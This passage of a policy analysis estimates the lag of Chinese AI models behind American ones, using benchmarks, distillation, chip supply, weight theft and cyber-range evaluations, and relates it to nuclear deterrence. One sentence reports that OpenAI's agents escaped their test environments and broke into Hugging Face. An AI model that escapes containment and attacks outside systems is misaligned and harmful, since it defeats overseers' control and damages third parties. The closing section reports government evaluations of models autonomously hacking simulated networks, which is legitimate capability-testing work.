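DeepSeek released V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model, in April 2026. DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that it was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). CAISI put the lag at eight months. V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 13 times as high, so on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

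Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added benchmarks that developers could not have trained on, including PortBench, an unpublished test of whether a model can rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
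|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing real software (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| School competition mathematics (public, 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Rewriting programs, PortBench (unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 (mostly unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro was close to Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tests and better at mathematics, but it was far behind on the unpublished tests. Developers can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on similar problems, or on the test questions themselves if they have leaked into the training data. Such gains may not carry over to new problems.

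CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so it is not neutral in a comparison with China. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and an unofficial analysis, *How far behind are open models*, reached a similar conclusion. That analysis used 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons. It divided each benchmark into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each step. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

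That analysis could overstate the lag on private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its scores. The hosting problem does not affect CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Private tests may also understate the lag, because developers train on the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks, public or private, and the large American companies see more real work from paying customers.

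CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, down from eight in CAISI's April figure. The fall may not reflect real progress, because the April figure gave a fifth of its weight to abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had done poorly, and the July figure left it out. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro. Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 61 per cent on the same test.

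The gap also varies by subject. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model to date. It solved 84 per cent of the problems on one mathematics test, against 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4, an American model that was then more than five months old. On repairing software, it scored 56 per cent against 67 for Opus 4. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends on how much weight each subject gets.

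### Kimi K3 and the "erased" lead

The largest dispute about the gap followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 had beaten the newest American models in a public vote on web page design, weeks after those models appeared. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought the gap could shrink to "weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

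The most careful reply, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), measured K3's lag in two ways. K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. But 58 per cent of that index consists of short coding problems and tasks in which the model uses software tools to complete a job, and K3 was particularly good at these. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the results available, which put K3 between American models from February and March, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. K3 also still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

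If current trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but will never catch up on the ECI. The forecast of overtaking assumes that Chinese scores keep rising faster than American ones, which they have done on that index only since autumn 2025.

Moonshot's own evidence was weaker. Its Kimi K3 model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or advanced mathematics. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments, placed K3 well below the best American models at hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four. thezvi added that the gap was fewer months than before, but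 that each month now brings more progress.

### The autumn of 2026

No Chinese developer released a comparable model for the next three months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger ones. In late October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other leading American models at 53.

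K3.1 Pro did less well on a different index from the same company, designed for comparing models over long periods. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that was 64 days old when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, no stronger Chinese open-weight model had come out, and the lag had grown to 93 days. This kind of lag drops when the follower releases a stronger model and then grows by a day every day, so an average over many months is a better guide than a measurement taken just after a Chinese release.

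Other recent figures are higher. The latest general estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page is four months, from May, but open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a September test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled furniture, about the same lag as in hacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

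| What the analyst measured | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average from 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, average to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 on the strict rule |
| Open-weight models, private tests, 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
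| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | 1.5, or about 5 on the ECI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 |

The estimates that give most weight to unpublished tests all put the gap at six months or more. They deserve more trust than the lower estimates for judging what a model could do on a new military problem.

### Why a percentage is not a lead

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent.

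These figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. If one model solves half the tasks on a difficult test and another solves 40 per cent, the weaker model's score is 20 per cent lower. On a test nine times easier, in the sense of the formula above, the same models would score 90 and about 86 per cent, a gap of about 5 per cent. The percentage gap therefore shrinks as models improve and a leaderboard's tests become easy for them, even if the models' relative abilities stay the same.

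Different leaderboards also show different gaps at the same time. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index until K3.1 Pro reduced the gap to 3. The 12-point gap was about 20 per cent of the leader's score of 58, in the same month that China Daily reported a gap of 3 per cent on another ranking.

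A percentage gap in test scores must be converted into months before it can be compared with the time needed to build satellites or hide missile trucks. That conversion depends on how quickly the leader gained its last few percentage points, which varies by test and period.

### Looking backwards and forwards

Nearly all these estimates look backwards. They ask how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The lead itself is the time the follower still needs to catch up, and nobody can observe that until it has passed. Let *D* be the gap in points, *g* the leader's gain in points per year and *f* the follower's. If both progress steadily, the two measures in years are

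backward-looking lag = *D* / *g*

forward-looking lag = *D* / *f*

The lag can be measured as the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, or as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic has recently gained about 18 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Moonshot about 14. With a gap of 8 points, Anthropic would have been at Moonshot's present level 5.3 months ago, but Moonshot would need about 7 months to reach Anthropic's.

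In July 2026, scaling01 also forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The trend for all Chinese models pointed to March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. Moonshot's own trend pointed to late December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months. Early evidence suggests that these forecasts slightly overestimated the lag. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview was almost level with Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used, which would mean that Moonshot matched Mythos Preview in October, after about six and a half months. But the forecasts were for the ECI, and K3 had already done better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on the ECI.

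Raschka's figures show a similar difference between two ways of measuring the lag. On 3 December the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and K3.1 Pro scored 337. That 31-point gap equals about four to six months of American progress at the average pace since June, but K3.1 Pro matched a model only three months old. The backward-looking measure gives a shorter lag because part of the American gain was too recent to affect it much.

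If a satellite project takes the leader 18 months, a follower that needs six months to build a countermeasure is safe as long as it trails by less than 12 months. All the backward-looking estimates from 2026 put the lag below 12 months, as do most of the forward-looking ones. Premise 2 therefore looks sound for weapons that take at least 18 months to build. It fails for a software change that takes three months, because a three-month lag would use up all the time to respond.

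All of this describes the gap while American companies release models as fast as they can. Chinese models owe some of their ability to American ones, so the gap might behave quite differently if American companies slowed down (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*).

### Models nobody outside has tested

Most of the estimates date a capability from its public release, but companies have their models earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and three and a half months before Fable 5 reached the public. If Fable 5 was about as capable as that version, K3.1 Pro passed that level four and a half months after the public release but eight months after Anthropic's staff first had it. A contributor to the forum discussion *It seems to me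 that the gap between US and Chinese models* made the same correction to an earlier comparison. Counting Anthropic's internal use of Mythos lengthened the gap from under two months to about six.

This delay may get longer. Companies sometimes withhold their best models because they worry about misuse or want to use them for their own research before competitors see them. A government planning a disarming strike would presumably have access to the best model, released or not, so the eight months in this example is closer to the relevant lead than Raschka's three. It is also much closer to the twelve-month threshold. If an American company kept a major advance to itself for half a year, the lead could cross that threshold without any change in the published figures.

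Chinese developers may also hold models back, but they have less reason to. Moonshot published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro within two weeks of announcing them. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most of its customers. A company that short of computing power probably did not have a much larger unreleased model. Secret work by the Chinese state is harder to rule out, and DeepSeek's shortage is only weak evidence about military laboratories.

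### What the tests leave out

A benchmark score measures how well one copy of a model does a task, not how many copies a country can run. A country that could put a million copies to work on designing interceptors would have an advantage over one that could run only a hundred thousand copies of an equally capable model. The score also doesn't fully reflect how much computing power each answer takes. According to thezvi, Moonshot's published results for K3 came from its most intensive setting, which typically uses far more text than the American models need for similar tests. CAISI limits how much text each model may use on its longer tasks, so its comparison is fairer in this respect. For these reasons, scaling01 thinks that even the ECI understates the American lead. "How the trailing side keeps up" discusses how much computing power each side has.

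No public benchmark covers the military engineering that a disarming strike would require, such as finding a submarine's wake in radar images, telling a decoy from a warhead or designing a cheaper interceptor. Results in other subjects are an unsafe guide, because one model's standing can vary widely between them. K3 was simultaneously ahead of every American rival at designing web pages, level with the best at writing efficient code for AI chips, and more than seven months behind at hard mathematics. Chinese models have generally done worst on unfamiliar problems, and much of the work on a disarming strike would be unfamiliar, so a lag of eight to ten months is a more reasonable guess for such work than three or four. However, the quality of the data may matter more than the quality of the model. An AI system learns to recognise a submarine from recordings of submarines, and the navies that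 hold those recordings do not publish them.

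## How the trailing side keeps up

When the United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some experts put the American lead in AI at three years or more. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, says the lead shrank to months as Chinese developers found better algorithms and adopted a "fast following" strategy. This supports premise 3 of the near-parity claim, that copying, theft and publication will keep the lead small. But during this period American companies sold access to nearly everything they built, and a government preparing a disarming strike would not sell access to the AI it planned to use.

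tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return from American laboratories, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It also includes practice tasks that Chinese companies buy for training, and the help that American models give Chinese programmers. Washington can try to cut off the derived part, but it has little influence over the rest.

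### Papers and open weights

Publication is the hardest channel to reverse, because published ideas can't be withdrawn. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and every laboratory could use it. American companies now publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety.

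Withholding a method does not always delay a follower for long. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and four months later DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its own method. Knowing that something can be done helps a follower avoid many dead ends. However, R1 is not a clear example of independent discovery, because OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

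Open-weight models are a more direct channel, since a laboratory that downloads a rival's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. Chinese developers benefited in this way when Meta's Llama models were the best open-weight models. The best ones are now Chinese, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on them. So China would lose little if American companies stopped releasing weights.

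Open weights still help Chinese companies learn from each other. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, but only three American companies seriously compete at the frontier. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, LongCat was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage depends on price as well as quality, so this does not show that Meituan is near the frontier, but it does suggest that the United States could not stop Chinese progress by crippling one or two companies.

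### Distillation

The leader spends a great deal of computing power getting a model to solve hard problems. Through distillation, a follower can train its own model on those solutions and give it much of the same skill with less computing power.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic could count only the traffic it had noticed on its own service. DeepSeek nevertheless released the strongest Chinese model two months later, so the amount of copying is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting model.

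*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by September, American federal agencies had also accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts in the article, however, thought that greater efficiency explained part of the Chinese progress. In November, Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* described an investigation of more than 300 documents, which found that Chinese developers were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

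Both the companies and the government have a stake in the accusations. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic cited distillation as a reason to tighten export controls, which would also weaken its competitors. But the accusations come from several sources, and they describe too much copying for it to be incidental.

It is harder to tell how much of China's position depends on distillation. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that most of it does. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, and the institute thinks a regular cycle of copying and release explains this better than independent invention. It suggests that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven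 months.

A steady lag is weak evidence that the trailing side keeps up by distilling the leader's models, because two sides that improve at the same pace for unrelated reasons also stay the same distance apart. A model that the leader announces but does not sell widely would be a better test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview provided such a test for two months, until a public model of about the same ability came out. A Chinese model that matched it in that time could hardly have been distilled from either one. The first apparent match came in October, after the public release, so both explanations remain possible.

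Distillation also has a limit, because a company that only copies can approach the model it copies from but has no obvious way to pass it. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* that the method narrows the gap but may keep China from reaching the frontier, and that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has warned that relying on it could hurt China. Chinese models did worst on unfamiliar problems in the tests described in "How far Chinese models trail American ones", which fits this worry, but training on public benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

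It is too early to say what the crackdown has changed. A commenter in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level an American model had first passed six months earlier. In July, Moonshot's previous model was about five months behind on the same index. This one-month difference could easily be chance, and Moonshot may have collected its training data before American companies tightened their checks.

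### Researchers who move

Researchers who change jobs carry unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Pimpale thinks this is a large part of why the leading American companies are so close in capability. Between China and the United States, however, researchers move mainly to the American side, which is ahead. Dan Wang argues in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026) that American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers with higher pay, talented colleagues and far more computing power.

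Some knowledge does move from the United States to China. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was setting up a company in China. Legal transfers of knowledge are probably more common, but they don't appear in court records.

A returning researcher's knowledge also goes out of date. If the pace of progress doubles, someone who left an American laboratory a year ago is as far behind as someone who left two years ago used to be. Staff movement therefore helps the trailing side less as AI speeds up research, unless people move more often.

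### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

The channels described so far supply ideas or skills, but a developer needs computing power to use them. Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told Congress in April 2026 that export controls and a shortage of capital both limit Chinese laboratories. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone, roughly four and a half times as much per year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

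Smuggled chips cover part of China's shortage. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that would be 200,000 chips. Depending on the model, they would have as much computing power as 200,000 to 500,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

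City Journal reports that the analysts Grunewald and Fist expect smuggling to become China's main source of AI computing power. The hardware seized in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than the annual enforcement budget of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and the Trump administration has asked for a 77 per cent increase.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, but it is not clear how strictly the government will enforce its controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle course more likely than either bargaining the controls away in a deal with China or enforcing them vigorously.

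### One-fourteenth of the largest American site

The best public measurement of China's own computing power comes from satellite images of cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined such images of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia for the Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much computing equipment it can hold. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

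Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales at the time to estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B would be operating in that space. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or about 12 per cent at the top of the interval.

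Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. If the smuggling estimate above is right, illegal imports would provide two to six times Horinger's computing capacity.

Estimates for whole countries vary more, partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate compares | Source | American advantage |
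|---|---|---|
| Largest American site and Horinger | Cottier and Bye | 14 to 1 |
| All AI computing power in each country | Parrack | 9 to 1 |
| All computing capacity in each country | Hoover Institution | 7 to 1 |
| Output of Nvidia and of Huawei | Somala and Bye | 25 to 1 |
| American output and Huawei's, 2026 | Hudson Institute | 43 to 1 up to 111 to 1 |

Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the steps that would help it most. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that American production in 2026 will equal about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei's will equal 62,000 to 160,000 (cited by the Hudson Institute).

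China has a larger share of the world's existing chips than of new production. If Huawei makes a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia but China has a ninth as much as the United States, much of China's supply must come from sources other than Huawei, including legal imports, smuggled chips, and other Chinese makers. Stricter enforcement of export controls could widen the gap considerably.

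### What stolen weights would be worth

Stealing a model's weights would give the follower the leader's exact capability at once. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. That is only mildly reassuring, since a competent thief would leave little evidence and the victim might not disclose the theft.

Security specialists have long thought that a state could steal a model's weights. A 2024 RAND report defined five levels of protection for weights and judged that reaching the highest, meant to stop the most capable states, would take years and government help. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

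Events in 2026 did not suggest that laboratory security had improved much. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) describes how a small security company, Hacktron, took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July, reached the company's internal code, and proposed a harmless change to prove it. Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal a laboratory's secrets. Stealing model weights would be harder than this implies, because they are enormous files that laboratories can guard separately from code. But a state would also have far more time than Hacktron needed.

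In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) also doubts that laboratories are on course to resist a state attacker without help. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and algorithms. Much of that judgement still relies on the 2024 report, and the newer evidence in the analysis is indirect. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a company cannot contain its own software, it may also struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

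Stealing a model's weights would still leave China behind the United States, because China could run far fewer copies. Parrack estimates that if both countries had the same model, the United States could deploy about nine times as much AI labour. If China spent half of its computing power on research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left for other work as China.

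Research speed grows more slowly than computing power, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack suggests that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor might do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. By the same relationship, a nine-to-one advantage would make research about three times as fast. If China stole the best American model today and both sides continued from there, after a year the United States would have made twelve months of progress and China the equivalent of four to six. The United States would then be six to eight months ahead, about the same lead it has now.

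*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, describes something similar. In the scenario, as the same forum thread recounts, China steals an American model and comes within about two months of the leader, and then a shortage of computing power slows China down.

China might not need to match American AI to protect its nuclear deterrent. It could give its missile forces first claim on its computing power, and designing decoys or planning truck movements probably takes a small share of it. Theft would help China most after a sudden American advance in software, when it might not develop the same tool in time. Theft would help least in a long contest of designs and counter-designs, because the side running more copies of its AI could work through more ideas.

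### If American laboratories slowed down

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately "pacing" the development of automated AI research. Several technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, also called for slower development. The common objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up.

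How far it would catch up depends on the split that tilmanr and Schaeffer describe. Let *g* be American progress in index points per year, and *h* the part of Chinese progress that is homegrown. Suppose that copying adds more when there is more to copy, in proportion *k* to the gap *D*. Chinese progress is then

*f* = *h* + *kD*,

and the gap stops changing when both sides move at the same speed, which happens at

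*D* = (*g* − *h*) / *k*.

The gap is 8 points and the United States gains 14 points a year, so China is now about seven months behind. The table shows what would happen if American progress slowed by half, or if it continued at the same pace and China could no longer copy anything.

| Homegrown share of Chinese progress | Eventual lag if American progress halves | Lag after one year if copying stops |
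|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 19 months |
| Half | None | 13 months |
| Three-quarters | China moves ahead | 10 months |

If China's AI progress depends entirely on American work, it slows when American progress slows, and the lag in months stays the same. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely on this effect in *How to pace the US frontier*, where they argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, an essay on the same letter, notes an apparent conflict between two popular views, that Chinese progress comes mostly from copying American models and that China would overtake a slower United States.

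If half of Chinese progress is homegrown, China would eventually catch up, but after a year of American progress at half speed it would still be between five and six months behind. Abu Baker similarly argues that a pause of about a month would not risk the lead. If three-quarters is homegrown, China would take the lead in a long slowdown. Nobody has measured the share, and it is hard to define because "Chinese" research uses smuggled chips and imported ideas.

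According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues in *We must pace the frontier* that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination. Premise 1 is meant to fill the same gap with a minimum lead.

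Parrack thinks the United States can slow its research by a few months without losing its real advantage, which is computing power. If so, slower American research would keep the two countries' models close in capability, but the United States could still run more copies.

### What would widen the lead

Secrecy is probably the strongest force slowing the trailing side. Companies already withhold their methods and have begun to withhold some models. A follower cannot distil a model it has no access to, so each month's delay before release adds about a month to its lag behind the true frontier. As AI does more of the research, more new ideas will also exist only inside the laboratory's own systems and will not spread through published papers or departing employees.

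Chinese companies may also become more secretive. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in 2025 without its weights, and other companies have the same commercial reason to charge for their best work. Secrecy would slow the spread of ideas among Chinese companies and might lead China to use its few chips less efficiently. It would also make Chinese progress harder for outsiders to measure, so an American government could overestimate its lead.

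Export controls work more slowly. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests how the controls could still be working. It is harder to stop one training run than to hold back a whole industry, so China can assemble enough chips to train a competitive model and still lack the chips to run it widely or try many new ideas. The controls have mostly limited how many copies of good models China can run. As AI does more of the research, running fewer copies will also slow China's progress.

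Ahmed warns of a lag of up to nine months and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and software, and the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would not by itself refute the near-parity claim, because it is below the twelve-month threshold for an 18-month satellite project. But it would leave a margin of only three months, and the delay between an American model's first internal use and its release could use up that margin.

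No one in Washington has a policy of leaving the channels open. Anthropic describes two futures for 2028. In the better one, democracies have a "commanding lead" because they tightened controls on chips and disrupted distillation. In the other, China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic regards a close race as destabilising. The near-parity claim is the opposite, at least for nuclear weapons, and the policies Anthropic recommends would weaken the mechanism that premise 3 relies on.

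### A secret government project

If the US government took over the leading laboratories and stopped them from publishing or selling their best work, the trailing side would lose most of the ways it now keeps up.

| Channel | What would remain |
|---|---|
| Published research | Ideas already public; almost nothing new |
| American open-weight models | Older or weaker models |
| Distillation | Only the models still on public sale |
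| Researchers who move | Spies and a few defectors |
| Smuggled and rented chips | Most of it, depending on enforcement |
| Theft of weights and algorithms | Possible, but harder |
| China's own research | All of it |

Secrecy would hinder distillation most, because distillation depends on outsiders being able to query the leader's models. If the US government let companies sell models a year older than its own, and Chinese developers trailed those by six months, China would be 18 months behind the secret frontier. If US satellites took 18 months to build, China would catch up only as they were finished, with no time to develop a countermeasure before then.

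Chip smuggling would continue, since it depends on customs officers and foreign dealers. Smuggled chips would not give China the secret project's discoveries, but they would support its own research. If that research accounts for half of China's present progress, the lag would pass twelve months about ten months after all copying stopped. If it accounts for three-quarters, the lag would take over a year and a half to pass twelve months.

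Theft would then matter more than any other channel. If theft were China's only way to learn from the American project, and American research ran two to three times as fast, the lag would return to twelve months within about a year and a half to two years of each theft. China would have to steal a new model at least that often to keep the lag from exceeding twelve months. Spying saved the Soviet bomb project only a year or two, because building the factories took most of the time. But China already has data centres, and a stolen model would work on the day it arrived.

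A government could protect model weights better than companies do today. It could confine the model to a few guarded sites, vet everyone with access and cut the computers off from outside networks. These measures would slow its own researchers, and the laboratories would need time to put them in place. Until then, the United States might have a model worth stealing protected only by commercial security.

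China would probably notice such a project, because American companies would stop releasing stronger models and a very large data centre is as visible from space as Horinger's cooling units were to Cottier and Bye. Learning what the model could do would be much harder, so China would have to decide whether to disperse its missiles and build decoys without knowing how far behind it was.

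## Hacking and intelligence analysis, which need little construction

A trailing country would have years to respond to new satellites and interceptors, because the leader must build them first and would struggle to hide them. But the leader could start using a better hacking tool, or a better program for searching satellite images, within weeks or months of having the necessary AI, and its rival might not notice. Premise 1 of the near-parity claim, that a disarming capability requires an AI lead above some minimum size, is therefore weakest for hacking and intelligence analysis. If software alone could disarm a nuclear state, a lead of a few months might be enough.

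### How long a hacking lead lasted in 2026

Outsiders can measure a lead in hacking fairly well, because the British and American governments run many models on the same tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

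Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish this range, The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also passed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had passed.

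Chinese models followed in the summer.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | June | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (China) | July | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models | by July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 came out 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. One success in ten attempts could be luck, so the average number of steps is a better guide. By that measure, K3 did slightly better than Opus 4.6, a model five months older, and clearly worse than Mythos Preview. On this range, K3 was between three and five months behind.

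K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

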